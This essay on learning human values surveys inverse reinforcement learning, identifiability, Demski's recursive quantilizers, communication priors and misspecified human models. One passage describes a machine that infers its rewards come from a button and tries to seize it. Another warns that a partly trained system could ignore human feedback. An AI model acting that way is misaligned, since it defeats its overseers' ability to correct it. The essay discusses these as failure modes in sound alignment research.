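Observation alone cannot supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as deciding sensibly. One source of these assumptions is a setting where the reward is already known. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win, and could then infer what servers believed about where to aim. The rules of tennis make that assumption safe, but there is no agreed measure of success for an evening at home.

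Assuming that people are nearly rational works in many ordinary cases. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%. Most drivers presumably know roughly what they want from a route. The assumption is less safe when people are addicted, grieving or exhausted.

A learner can infer values from a person's irrational behaviour if it knows what kind of mistakes the person makes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two nearby rewards is larger, so the learner can't tell from the move which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner which one it is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a language model's preferences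 together with a fixed list of flaws, such as lapses, a habit of repeating itself and planning only one step ahead. The method would have to misread any systematic flaw missing from the list as a preference or as one of the listed flaws.

Varying the environment can expose mistakes that affect a person's choices only in some situations. If the woman takes coffee only because the tin is nearest the door, moving the tin will show this. But varying the environment cannot expose a mistake that reverses her choices everywhere.

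Asking the woman whether she likes coffee does not settle the matter, because her answer is also behaviour. Someone who chooses the opposite of what she likes might also say the opposite, so the learner needs an assumption about how accurately people describe their tastes. Suppose the designers assume that people do so correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another. If a coffee-drinker says she likes coffee, either she chooses well and has described her taste correctly, or she chooses badly and has described it wrongly. Her statement therefore multiplies the odds that people choose well by 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. A statement that contradicts the speaker's choice divides those odds by 1.5. If 600 people in a thousand make statements that match their choices and 400 do not, even odds become more than 10³⁵ to 1.

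That result depends on what the designers fix. Suppose they let the assistant learn how reliable speech is, starting with odds of 3 to 1 that people are right about their tastes 60% of the time rather than 40%. A population that chooses badly and is right 40% of the time produces the same 600 agreements as one that chooses well and is right 60% of the time. The odds that people choose well then rise only to about 3 to 1, and observing more people cannot raise them further.

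The designers need only specify that people are right about their tastes more often than not. The assistant can then learn whether the rate is 60% or 90%, and pooling still rules out the mirrored population. No number of observed choices could rule it out without this short top-level assumption, and the hierarchy makes the assumption far more powerful.

The woman might drink a third cup because she wants it or because she cannot resist it. If she says the next day that it was a mistake, that is evidence about both what she wants and how she decides. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases. A learner that simply accepted her assessment might therefore accept a different one a day later.

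Evidence from inside the decision-maker can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Staying in the hand would make sense if she wanted money and judged from her cards that she would win, or if she wanted to flatter Bob by losing and judged from his confidence that he would win. If Alice were a computer program, inspecting her code could show whether she was assessing the cards or Bob. However, someone would still have to establish that a variable called "probability of winning" represented that probability. Interpreting activity in a human brain would raise the same problem.

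### Ambiguities that do no harm

Not every ambiguity matters as much as the mirror image. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Doubling all of one person's rewards is harmless in this sense when the purpose is to find that person's best actions, because those stay the same. It may not be harmless when an assistant has to compromise between two people. If a father values quiet at 3 and his daughter values music at 2, an assistant that goes by the higher number chooses quiet, but if her rewards are doubled, it chooses music.

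Another harmless change gives each situation a potential, Φ, and adjusts the reward for every step:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Here γ is the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9, the kitchen has a potential of 10 and all other rooms have 0. Entering the kitchen then adds 9 points, each further step there subtracts 1, and leaving subtracts 10. For someone who starts outside the kitchen, these changes add up to zero after discounting, whether the person leaves at once or stays for ever. The changes therefore give that person no reason to behave differently.

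*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results of this kind to very general sets of situations and actions. If people choose well with random errors of a known form, and their circumstances stay the same, their behaviour determines the reward function, except for changes in potential and the rewards in situations that never arise. Such results exclude the tie between a person and their mirror image by assuming that people tend to choose what is better for them.

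Behaviour can leave an ambiguity about someone's values that does no harm until circumstances change. Suppose a man walks through a park each day without knowing whether it will rain, and it rains half the time. His choice may show that the walk is worth 5 to him on average, but that could mean 10 in sunshine and 0 in rain, or 0 in sunshine and 10 in rain. If the weather changes and it rains on nine days in ten, the walk is worth 1 on average in the first case and 9 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of outcomes change, what a learner with this kind of ambiguity knows may place almost no constraint on the new value of the affected actions.

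Rawat and Rust report that observing people in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant, given assumptions about how they decide. Even when several rewards remain possible, some predictions about new circumstances hold for all of them. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, conclude that an AI agent's past behaviour may not determine its next choice, even assuming that the agent is competent and chooses optimally, because different beliefs about causes can fit the same record. The record can sometimes rule out particular acts, however. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone could remove all ambiguity about rewards outside very narrow domains, or build an entirely correct model of human decisions.

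### How do people manage?

People face the same problem and still learn a great deal about what others want. Schwarzer and colleagues cite evidence that they have little trouble allowing for one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

A shared psychology could be a simple source of these assumptions. A guest at breakfast knows from her own experience that she dislikes burns, enjoys warmth and usually reaches for what she likes. If she assumes that others resemble her, she can in effect use herself as a demonstrator with known rewards, and she can take a wince as a sign of dislike. She could not have learned what a wince means just by watching people, because in a fully mirrored population people wince at what they enjoy.

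These shared assumptions settle some questions better than others. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People may therefore agree that burns are bad but disagree about whether drinking a third cup of coffee shows weakness.

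Someone might object that the mirrored population could not exist. Bellot and colleagues mention Daniel Dennett's view that people attribute goals and beliefs to a system because doing so explains its behaviour. If that is all it means to have a goal, a woman who seeks out coffee, praises it and never regrets it cannot secretly hate it. Near-rationality would then be part of what wanting something means, but designers would still have to build that meaning into the machine.

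A machine starts with no breakfast preferences of its own. It could learn from human writing how people attribute wants, regrets and mistakes to one another, and a language model might learn to do this much as people do. But to treat these attributions as true, the machine would have to assume that people are usually right about one another, because the mirrored population could have written the same sentences and been wrong every time.

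## Can a learner have no fixed top level?

Adding a level to test whether people are usually right about one another would only introduce a new assumption, because any hierarchy with a final level is equivalent to a single fixed prior. Abram Demski, who described this regress, has tried to design a learner that has no final level and lets people correct every level.

### Learning without a gold standard

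Demski wants a machine to learn what people mean by "should" the way children learn a language. In *Learning Normativity*, he points out that there are right and wrong ways to use English but no complete authority on which is which. Native speakers make mistakes, so a child cannot just copy them. Adults correct some errors and miss others, and the grammar rules they can state have exceptions. Nearly every child learns anyway, and some end up writing better than their teachers. Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda in 2021, object that a language has no single correct usage, since journalism and fiction have different standards. Standards also differ between households.

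Demski's first requirement is that the machine treat no feedback as certain. If a parent complains about the household assistant's tidying, the assistant could count the complaint as, say, 4-to-1 evidence that the tidying was wrong, which later evidence can outweigh. It should also be able to revise that ratio. Three such complaints multiply the odds by 64, but if the assistant then learns that this parent complains about everything just before lunch, the odds should return to what they were before the complaints.

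The second requirement is that designers never give the machine a score to maximise without reservation, whether the score measures tidiness, success at learning values, or success at learning how to learn them. The machine therefore has to learn at every level. People cannot give feedback on an endless series of levels, so lessons from one level have to carry over to others. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly every level.

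People must also be able to correct how the machine reached an answer. Suppose it receives a reward whenever someone presses a button. The hypothesis that best predicts its rewards is that they come from the button, and a machine that acts on this hypothesis may try to seize the button. Demski argues that judging the machine's answers cannot remove the hypothesis, because the hypothesis predicts rewards accurately. A person could still tell the machine that this is the wrong way to think about rewards. Demski wants such corrections to apply to every part of the machine, because any exempt part would be a new fixed top level.

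### What striking out a hypothesis teaches

The simplest way to reject a line of thought in a Bayesian learner is to remove a hypothesis. Suppose the assistant has four explanations of what the parents want, each with a probability of 25%. The first is that they want to hear that the rooms are tidy, and the second is that they want the mess hidden where they won't look. Both confuse what the parents want with what earns their praise. The other two are that the parents want clear rooms and that they want the children's games left alone. A parent who discovers the first explanation removes it.

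| What the parents want | Before | After a simple strike | After a strike, with a variable for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| To hear that the rooms are tidy | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| The mess hidden | 25% | 33% | 10% |
| Clear rooms | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| Games left alone | 25% | 33% | 45% |

After the simple strike, the other three explanations share the lost probability equally. The idea of hiding the mess becomes more probable, although the parent's objection should have cast doubt on it too. Ordinary evidence can count against both hypotheses in a family, because both may have predicted it badly, whereas a strike only removes one hypothesis and leaves the odds between the others unchanged.

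Demski makes this point about Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner whose hypotheses are computer programs. Programs that begin with the same code form a family, and removing one makes the others in that family more probable. A person would have to find and remove every harmful program separately.

The last column shows the result if the assistant also has a variable for which family is sound, starting at even odds. The true explanation always belongs to the sound family. Suppose parents never condemn the true explanation, condemn a false one from the sound family 20% of the time, and condemn one from the unsound family 90% of the time. Hiding the mess then gets a weight of 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05, and each explanation in the other family gets 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225. Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives 10%, 45% and 45%.

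The strike now has the right effect, but only because the assistant grouped the explanations well. It might instead have grouped "to hear that the rooms are tidy" with "clear rooms", since both concern tidiness. The same strike would then have lowered the probability of clear rooms to 10% and raised the probability of hiding the mess to 45%.

To learn which grouping is right, the assistant needs hypotheses about groupings. If a parent rules out one bad grouping, similar ones become more probable, and the same problem arises one level up. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* rejects a design with only two levels because the hypotheses at the second level are as likely to be harmful as those at the first, and nobody can correct them.

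Demski would rather have hypotheses evaluate one another and themselves. He admits that this seems to break Bayes' rule. An observation that changed the learner's trust in some hypotheses would also change its trust in the hypotheses they evaluate. Its trust in a hypothesis could even depend on its trust in that same hypothesis.

### Quantilizers that choose quantilizers

As a proof of concept, Demski proposes a system built from quantilizers, which optimise only mildly. A quantilizer draws options from a "safe distribution" that rarely produces catastrophic ones, ranks them with a value function, and picks one at random from the top-ranked share, whose size is set by a threshold.

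Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary tidying plans would be catastrophic, and the quantilizer keeps the top 10%. Even if the value function puts every catastrophic plan at the top, they make up at most one in 100 of the plans it keeps. In general,

chance of catastrophe after selection ≤ c ÷ q

where c is the chance of catastrophe in the safe distribution and q is the share kept. A machine that always took the top-ranked plan could choose a catastrophic one every time.

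In a recursive quantilizer, other quantilizers choose the value function, safe distribution and threshold. Each candidate is a package that contains all three, along with an answer to the user's question. A quantilizer takes the value function from one package, the safe distribution from a second and the threshold from a third, and uses them to select a new package. Earlier quantilizers selected each of those three packages in the same way. With ten levels, the final package depends on 59,049 starting ones.

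Instead of an endless tree, Demski looks for a stationary distribution. This is a set of probabilities over packages such that, if three packages drawn from it are used to select a new one, the new one follows the same probabilities. Adding another level would not change these probabilities, so the user can draw a package and take its answer.

A simpler case shows how a system can settle in this way. Suppose a learner divides its trust between two hypotheses, and each includes a recommendation about how to divide it. The modest hypothesis recommends 60% for itself and 40% for its rival. The immodest one recommends 90% for itself and 10% for its rival. The learner averages the recommendations, weighted by its present trust:

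new trust in the immodest hypothesis = 0.9 × present trust in it + 0.4 × present trust in the modest one

Repeated rounds bring the immodest hypothesis's share of trust to 80%, where it stays. This final share doesn't depend on the starting one, but the process favors the hypothesis that assigns more trust to itself. If each hypothesis assigned all the trust to itself, the rounds would leave every starting division unchanged.

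### Many places to settle

Each choice in a recursive quantilizer combines several packages, so the system can settle in different places depending on where it starts. Suppose packages are either good or bad, and three packages select a good one whenever at least two of them are good. If x is the share of good packages, the next round's share is

3x² − 2x³

The share of good packages reaches 99.8% after six rounds if it starts at 60%, and falls to 0.2% if it starts at 40%. It stays constant if the packages are all good, all bad or exactly half and half, though the slightest change to the even mixture would push it towards all good or all bad.

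Demski expects many "crazy fixed points", so he needs a way to steer toward a desirable one. He identifies each stationary distribution by a starting distribution that leads to it. When people give feedback about a package, the learner changes the probabilities of the starting distributions that would produce it. People can therefore give feedback about answers, value functions or ways of judging value functions, and all of it affects the same probabilities.

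This makes the starting distribution a top level, as Demski recognises. Harmful starting packages could select innocent-looking ones with subtle bugs and then disappear from later rounds, so people who examined the final distribution would not find them. People could remove harmful packages from the starting distribution directly, but the learner would not generalise from this, for the same reason as with the four explanations. Demski considers requiring the starting distribution to be stationary, so that feedback at any stage would also apply to the start, but he doesn't know how to find such a distribution without running packages that might be harmful.

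He considers another fault more serious. Something has to translate a parent's complaint into a change in the probabilities of packages, and in this design the translation is permanent. If the assistant later learns to ignore complaints made before lunch, it cannot apply this better interpretation to the feedback that already shaped it, so the three earlier complaints still count for 64 to 1.

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, also from 2020, tries to fix this by keeping all the original feedback. The first round takes the feedback literally, so people can always influence the system through it. Each later round reinterprets the feedback using the packages that the previous round selected, and so can work out what people meant. Ideally, designers would restart the process whenever they received new feedback, so that early comments would have no special power over later ones. Demski accepts that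 constant restarts would be impractical, but without them a partly trained system might become so sure that people are mistaken that it ignores their feedback.

Repetition also weakens the safety guarantee. With a threshold of 10%, each round can multiply the limit on the chance of catastrophe by ten, so a limit of one in 1,000 can rise to 100% after three rounds, which guarantees nothing. Demski hopes that each round will also improve the system's ability to detect catastrophes. If the first round carried a 1% risk and each later round carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 2%. But the system itself would have to estimate these risks, and one bad estimate could undermine all the later ones.

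The target may also be too small. Demski thinks many value systems are as consistent as ours and would reproduce themselves just as reliably. Suppose one package in a million leads to our values and one in 10,000 leads to some other stable system that we would find catastrophic. To reach ours, the quantilizer has to keep about one package in a million. The upper limit on the probability of catastrophe is then 0.0001 ÷ 0.000001, or 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Starting from a good system and considering only small changes to it would help, but designers would need the good system first.

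Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point, but he kept the requirements. His series *Pointing at Normativity* continues with essays including *Complete Feedback* and *Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence*.

### How high can human feedback reach?

Rohin Shah questioned whether people could give good feedback at ever higher levels, since people thinking abstractly often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski agreed in the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II* that this was a significant barrier, but replied that the learner only has to be able to accept feedback at every level and can generalise to levels where it receives none.

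Shah asked whether five levels would be enough if people could give no feedback at the sixth. Demski supposed that people might fail there because they cannot keep so many levels in mind. He wants the machine to reason as if it had the feedback they would give with better memories, to the extent that they would consider better memories an improvement. A machine that simply extended the pattern of their feedback might copy their confusion. But the machine Demski wants would need to know which changes to a person count as improvements, which is itself a question about values.

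A simple count suggests that a learner has more ideas to choose between at higher levels, though the same feedback might teach it more there if it had fewer. Suppose a learner has four hypotheses and can divide probability among them only in quarters. There are 35 possible priors, and dividing probability among those in the same way gives 73,815 possible priors over priors. A strong preference for simplicity could rule out most of these. The higher levels may seem smaller only because people find it harder to tell the ideas there apart. It is usually easier to foresee the results of one action than those of adopting an entire ethical theory.

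Shah also doubted that designers need every level. Shah suggested that the usual feedback model, in which people choose well apart from random errors, may work mainly because it treats no single choice as certain, and that a system trained with it could still learn to interpret instructions more subtly than the model does. Demski objected that the model treats the most common choice as the most valued one, so a very capable learner would draw the wrong conclusion when mistakes outnumber good choices.

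Shah agreed, but he would improve the feedback model as systems became more capable rather than look for a method that works at any level of capability. Demski answered that designers who keep improving the model by hand will eventually want to automate the process. He also worried that a system might be more capable than its performance suggests, so designers would not know when their model had become inadequate. Shah's approach can begin without a complete theory, but he acknowledged that it depends on designers noticing a failure while they can still correct it.

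### Treating instructions as messages

John Wentworth proposed a different way to close the series of levels, using a communication prior, which assumes that people choose their words to be understood. In the example from *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which, but she can send only one of three messages.

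| Alice's message | What it means literally | What Bob concludes from her choice |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Circle | Circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, 50% each | Triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, 33% each | Square |

If Alice had the circle, she would say it was round, because that would leave Bob in no doubt. So "red" must mean the triangle. She would use the message about the pipe only if neither of the other messages helped, so it must mean the square. Alice can anticipate this reasoning when she chooses her message, and Bob can anticipate that in turn. These further rounds do not change the answer, so the endless series of guesses about guesses has reached a fixed point.

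Wentworth notes that many arrangements can satisfy the condition for a fixed point. Suppose Bob takes "red" to mean the circle and the message about the pipe to mean the triangle or the square, with equal probability. If Alice knows this, she sends the message about the pipe when she has the triangle, because that gives Bob a 50% chance of guessing correctly and "red" gives him none. Her choices then confirm Bob's interpretation, so this arrangement is also a fixed point, though it works less well than the first. Wentworth reaches the better one because he starts from the literal meanings.

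An AI could treat its designers' instructions, and even its own source code, as messages of this kind. If the code contained a mistake, the AI might recognise that the designers had intended something else. This would work only if its initial model of human communication was accurate enough for later corrections to improve it. Wentworth says that the idea solves almost none of the core problems of alignment, and that it still needs a good enough model of people and what they value.

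In the comments on *Learning Normativity*, Demski accepted that his design did not account for the fact that people are trying to communicate. But he did not want to build in one model of communication, because the machine might never improve on it. He preferred to first work out how a machine could learn at every level, and then teach it about communication. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory showing that a machine could improve on its initial model.

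A machine that can override everything has no fixed rule to fall back on. If Alice has the circle and carelessly says "red", a literal-minded Bob still gives the circle a 50% chance, while a more sophisticated Bob has wrongly ruled it out.

### Uncertainty about how to act

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face a similar regress. Someone who doesn't know which moral theory is right still needs a rule for acting, but may be unsure of that rule too, and of any rule for choosing between rules. Some philosophers stop the regress by holding that at least one norm applies to everyone, whatever they believe, which is another fixed top level. In some cases, though, the regress settles without one.

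Suppose a woman could help a stranger by breaking a promise. She gives equal probability to two moral theories, which value this act at 1 and 0. She is also evenly divided between two rules for handling such uncertainty. One rule values the act at the average, 0.5. The other is more cautious and values it at 0.25, midway between the average and the worst case. Since she is unsure which rule is right, she applies both rules again to these two answers, and then to the next two.

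| Level | Average rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.332 |

The answers approach one third from both sides. She never has to decide which rule is correct, and no finite level determines the final answer.

The process converges because each rule gives an answer strictly between the lowest and highest values it receives. Convergence also requires that she give the rules the same weights at every level and that small changes in the values not make the answers jump. A rule that considers only the worst case breaks the first condition. Suppose she gives that rule 1% of the weight at every level and the average rule 99%, and considers an act that is 99% likely to be worth 1 and otherwise worth 0. The average rule values the act at 0.99 at the first level and 0.98 at the second. By the 500th level the value is below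 0.01, and it continues to approach zero, so a rule with only 1% of the weight determines the result. If she also gave some weight at every level to a rule that considers only the best case, the range of answers would never narrow.

Even when the process converges, the limit depends on her starting weights. The act in the table ends up worth about 0.45 if she gives the average rule 90% and the cautious rule 10%, and about 0.26 if she reverses those weights. With an alternative worth 0.4, she would break the promise in the first case and keep it in the second.

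### What a fixed point leaves fixed

In *Normativity*, Demski (2020) answers the regress with a level that oversees itself, and compares this level to the size of an infinite set. Adding an item to an infinite set does not increase its size, and adding an overseer to such a level should likewise make no difference.

A reader, Bunthut, objected that a fixed point exists only within a formal system, and that the learner cannot revise that system's assumptions. If it could revise everything, only physics would limit where it ended up. Demski compared his proposal to a programmable computer, whose hardware is fixed but allows an enormous variety of programs. Solomonoff induction can also learn a great variety of programs, but it can never doubt Bayes' rule as the way to choose among them, and Demski wants a learner that could. He accepts that something stays fixed, but wants it to constrain the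 learner as little as possible.

It is harder to require little of the starting point. As Jérémy notes, a learner that judges itself depends heavily on its initial prior, and such learners are not guaranteed to reach the same conclusions. Checking for consistency does not identify the right ones. A learner that started by assuming the mirrored population, in which people choose and praise what they dislike, could interpret people's choices, complaints and comments on its methods to fit that assumption, and every level would support the others.

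A fixed point therefore does not remove the starting assumptions, which remain in the procedure for revising beliefs and in whatever selects one fixed point over another. But these assumptions can be much less exact than a finished specification. In the example with good and bad packages, any start above 50% leads to the same result, so designers do not need to know whether they began at 60% or 90%. The assumption that people are right about their own tastes more often than not was similarly loose, and it was enough to rule out the mirrored population.

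Wentworth suggests using simple models to find out how wide the range of acceptable starting points is and which kinds of error matter most. Designers would then know how much they have to get right before they let a system revise itself. If a system starts outside that range, each round of revision makes matters worse, because the packages used to judge the next round get worse too.

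## What happens when the top-level prior is wrong?

A learner whose top-level prior is too far from the truth may never reach it. Designers might give the true hypothesis too little probability or leave it out altogether. They might also misjudge how people's behaviour reflects their values, or assume that people are more alike than they are. More data usually corrects a probability that was too low, but with the other errors it can make the learner more certain of something false.

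### Too little probability

Suppose the learner drawing marbles starts at 1,000 to 1 against the one-colour rule, which is true. Each matching pair doubles the odds in favour of the rule, so ten bags bring them to about even and twenty bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. A learner with no initial preference would reach about 1,000 to 1 after ten bags, so the learner with the bad prior needs ten more. If the learner starts by giving the rule a probability of zero, no number of bags will raise it.

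A wrong prior takes more observations to correct when each one is less informative. If each evening with a family favours the truth by only 1.1 to 1, the household assistant needs 73 evenings to offset prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against the truth. Until then, it acts on the wrong belief, much as most adults in the blicket experiments kept choosing a single block.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, set a limit on this cost for a method called Thompson sampling. At each step, the learner draws one possible set of rewards at random from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that set were true. Compared with the same method using the correct prior,

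loss in total reward ≤ 2 × H² × TV × B

Here H is the number of steps in the task. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities for any one event. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions.

Suppose B is 1, TV is 0.001 and the assistant serves a family for ten evenings. The loss from the wrong prior is then at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. Over 100 evenings, it is at most 20 out of 100. H is squared because an early mistake can affect every later evening. The wrong prior changes the course of events with probability at most 2 × H × TV, and the resulting loss can be up to B on each of the H evenings. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this fast for some priors.

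The limit is of no use for very long tasks, but in those tasks a learner that gave the truth any probability at all should eventually recover. The limit matters when time is short, as when a news site can recommend only a few articles before a new reader leaves. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations of one learner watching another. A wrong prior caused the largest errors early on, and those errors generally shrank as observations accumulated.

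A learner corrects an error more slowly at a level where it has few cases. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2004) analysed eight schools' experiments with coaching for the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which had scores from 200 to 800. The top-level unknown was how much the benefit of coaching varied from school to school. With a flat prior on this spread, the data supported values from zero to about 20 points. Another common prior, also meant to be neutral, put most of its weight between 0.5 and 5 points, and the resulting estimate of the spread closely matched that prior. As a result, the analysis pulled the schools' separate estimates closer together.

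With only three of the schools, the flat prior failed in the opposite direction. It left too much probability on implausibly large differences between schools, so each school's estimate drew too little on data from the others. Gelman replaced it with a prior that is nearly flat up to 50 points and then declines gradually. A value learner with only a few countries or religions to compare could likewise depend heavily on a prior that its designers thought was neutral.

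### A truth that is not on the list

Suppose the assistant has only two hypotheses about a family. If the children's games matter most, the parents leave the train track out on 80% of evenings, and if clear rooms matter most, on 20%. In fact, the parents leave everything in place whenever the grandfather is staying, which is 60% of evenings. Each evening with the track out multiplies the odds in favour of games by four, and each evening without it divides them by four. After 30 evenings with the track out and 20 without, the odds in favour of games are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

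The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Poli and colleagues used in their study of infants, also measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth. For an event that happens with probability p, and to which the hypothesis gives probability q,

distance = p × log₂(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

The games hypothesis is 0.15 bits from the truth and the clear-rooms hypothesis is 0.55 bits away, so each evening adds 0.40 bits of evidence for games on average. Over 50 evenings that adds up to 20 bits, which is again odds of about a million to one.

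A Bayesian learner normally settles on whichever of its hypotheses is closest in this sense. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews the theory and notes that a prior's influence fades with more data, while the effect of a wrong model generally does not. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters, so even a very flexible learner can end up at the nearest wrong answer. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers learners whose actions affect what they observe, so that the closest hypothesis depends on their past actions. For example, an assistant that clears the floor at six o'clock every day will collect different evidence from one that waits.

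A learner can also become certain when its hypotheses are equally bad. If the parents leave the track out on exactly half of all evenings, neither hypothesis is closer to the truth. In 100 evenings, the counts of the two outcomes will differ by ten or more about 37% of the time, and the assistant will then give odds of at least a million to one to a hypothesis that is ahead only by chance. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) discusses this effect and cites a worse one that Grünwald and Langford found in 2007. With infinitely many hypotheses, a Bayesian learner can keep most of its belief on bad ones for ever, moving from one to another without settling on the best.

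The learner's own uncertainty estimates give little protection. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that when the model is wrong, a range that should contain the right value 95% of the time may contain it far less often, even if the learner is converging on the right quantity.

Extra levels can spread such an error from home to home. If the assistant assumes that every household has one main concern, it will label a household that has several with whichever fits best, then use that label as evidence about the next home. Visiting more homes will make it more confident about which concerns are common, even though many of the households it counted have no main concern.

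### Misreading what people choose

A feedback model can be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) introduce this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* with the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping catches her eye. She does not notice the cheaper packet beside it, which contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

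Simulated people demonstrated routes across small grids containing lava, with two points for reaching the goal. The robot always knew about the route the person took but had a wrong list of the alternatives. In the typical run this error did no harm, because the robot still chose an equally good route. But the average loss was 2.06 points when the person could not take the best route and also had options unknown to the robot, compared with 0.23 points or less for every other kind of error.

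The largest losses came when the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. For example, a person with two bad routes picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot believes that shorter routes with less lava were available, the person seems to have picked the worst one, and the robot infers that people prefer lava and longer routes. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of giving the robot too many alternatives, because this makes such reversals less likely. They also prove that errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from the real list of options and the robot's assumed list, and each list is equally likely to be the real one.

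An error about how people decide can do similar damage. *Human irrationality* found that using the wrong model of a person's irrationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the person sees everything and errs only at random concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

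No model of human choice will ever be exactly right, so designers need to know whether a nearly right one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that in the worst case it is not. For any set of demonstrations with continuously varying actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose real reward is far from the inferred one. This person has an extra tendency to take exactly the actions recorded in the demonstrations. Hong and colleagues do not expect this case in practice, because real people are unlikely to be biased towards precisely those actions.

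Their second answer is more hopeful. Under a condition on how behaviour varies with reward,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error of the human model

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c measures how sharply a reward's fit to the evidence worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. If c is 0.5 and the model's error is 0.01, the typical error in the reward is at most 0.2, and a better model lowers this limit. Roughly, the condition requires that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet this condition, though they give a simple navigation problem that does not.

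The researchers tested this with ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the learner's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to one that imitated these players, the learner's estimate of where the pad was steadily improved.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They score the difference between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every way of behaving identically. They prove that a learner that is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which the two rewards are almost unrelated. The same holds for errors about how actions lead to outcomes, but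 misjudging how randomly a person chooses does no harm in their setting.

Changes of potential normally leave behaviour alone, but they can affect it when the assumed discount rate is wrong. Suppose a person multiplies rewards by 0.91 for each step of delay, and the assistant assumes 0.9. The assistant then cannot tell the person's reward from one that also adds 900 points for entering the kitchen, subtracts 100 for each further step there and subtracts 1,000 for leaving, because these changes cancel at 0.9. At 0.91, entering the kitchen and staying there appears to lose the person 111 points. Multiplying all the changes by a thousand makes the distortion a thousand times larger, so no error in the discount rate is small enough to be safe.

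Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for coffee are very close, but they lead to opposite choices of drink. Hong and colleagues' linear limit on the model's error can also be too weak to be useful. With four possible actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99, the limit is 400, which is more than the error could ever be.

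But the two papers are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee across all possible rewards, while every experiment by Hong and colleagues had a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the possible rewards could not differ by hidden changes in potential. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one remains. Designers can do this for a landing pad, but to do it for human values they would already have to know a good deal about those values.

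Later results mostly add conditions under which the damage stays limited. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers demonstrators whose behaviour a slightly different reward would explain exactly. If the learner misjudges how consistently they choose, the limit on their shortfall grows with the square of the error, so a 10% misjudgement contributes 25 times less than a 50% one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) obtains guarantees for people who are still learning a task, but only under assumptions such as that their errors are random and take a known form. The paper notes that a person could choose in exactly that way only if they already knew the value of each action perfectly.

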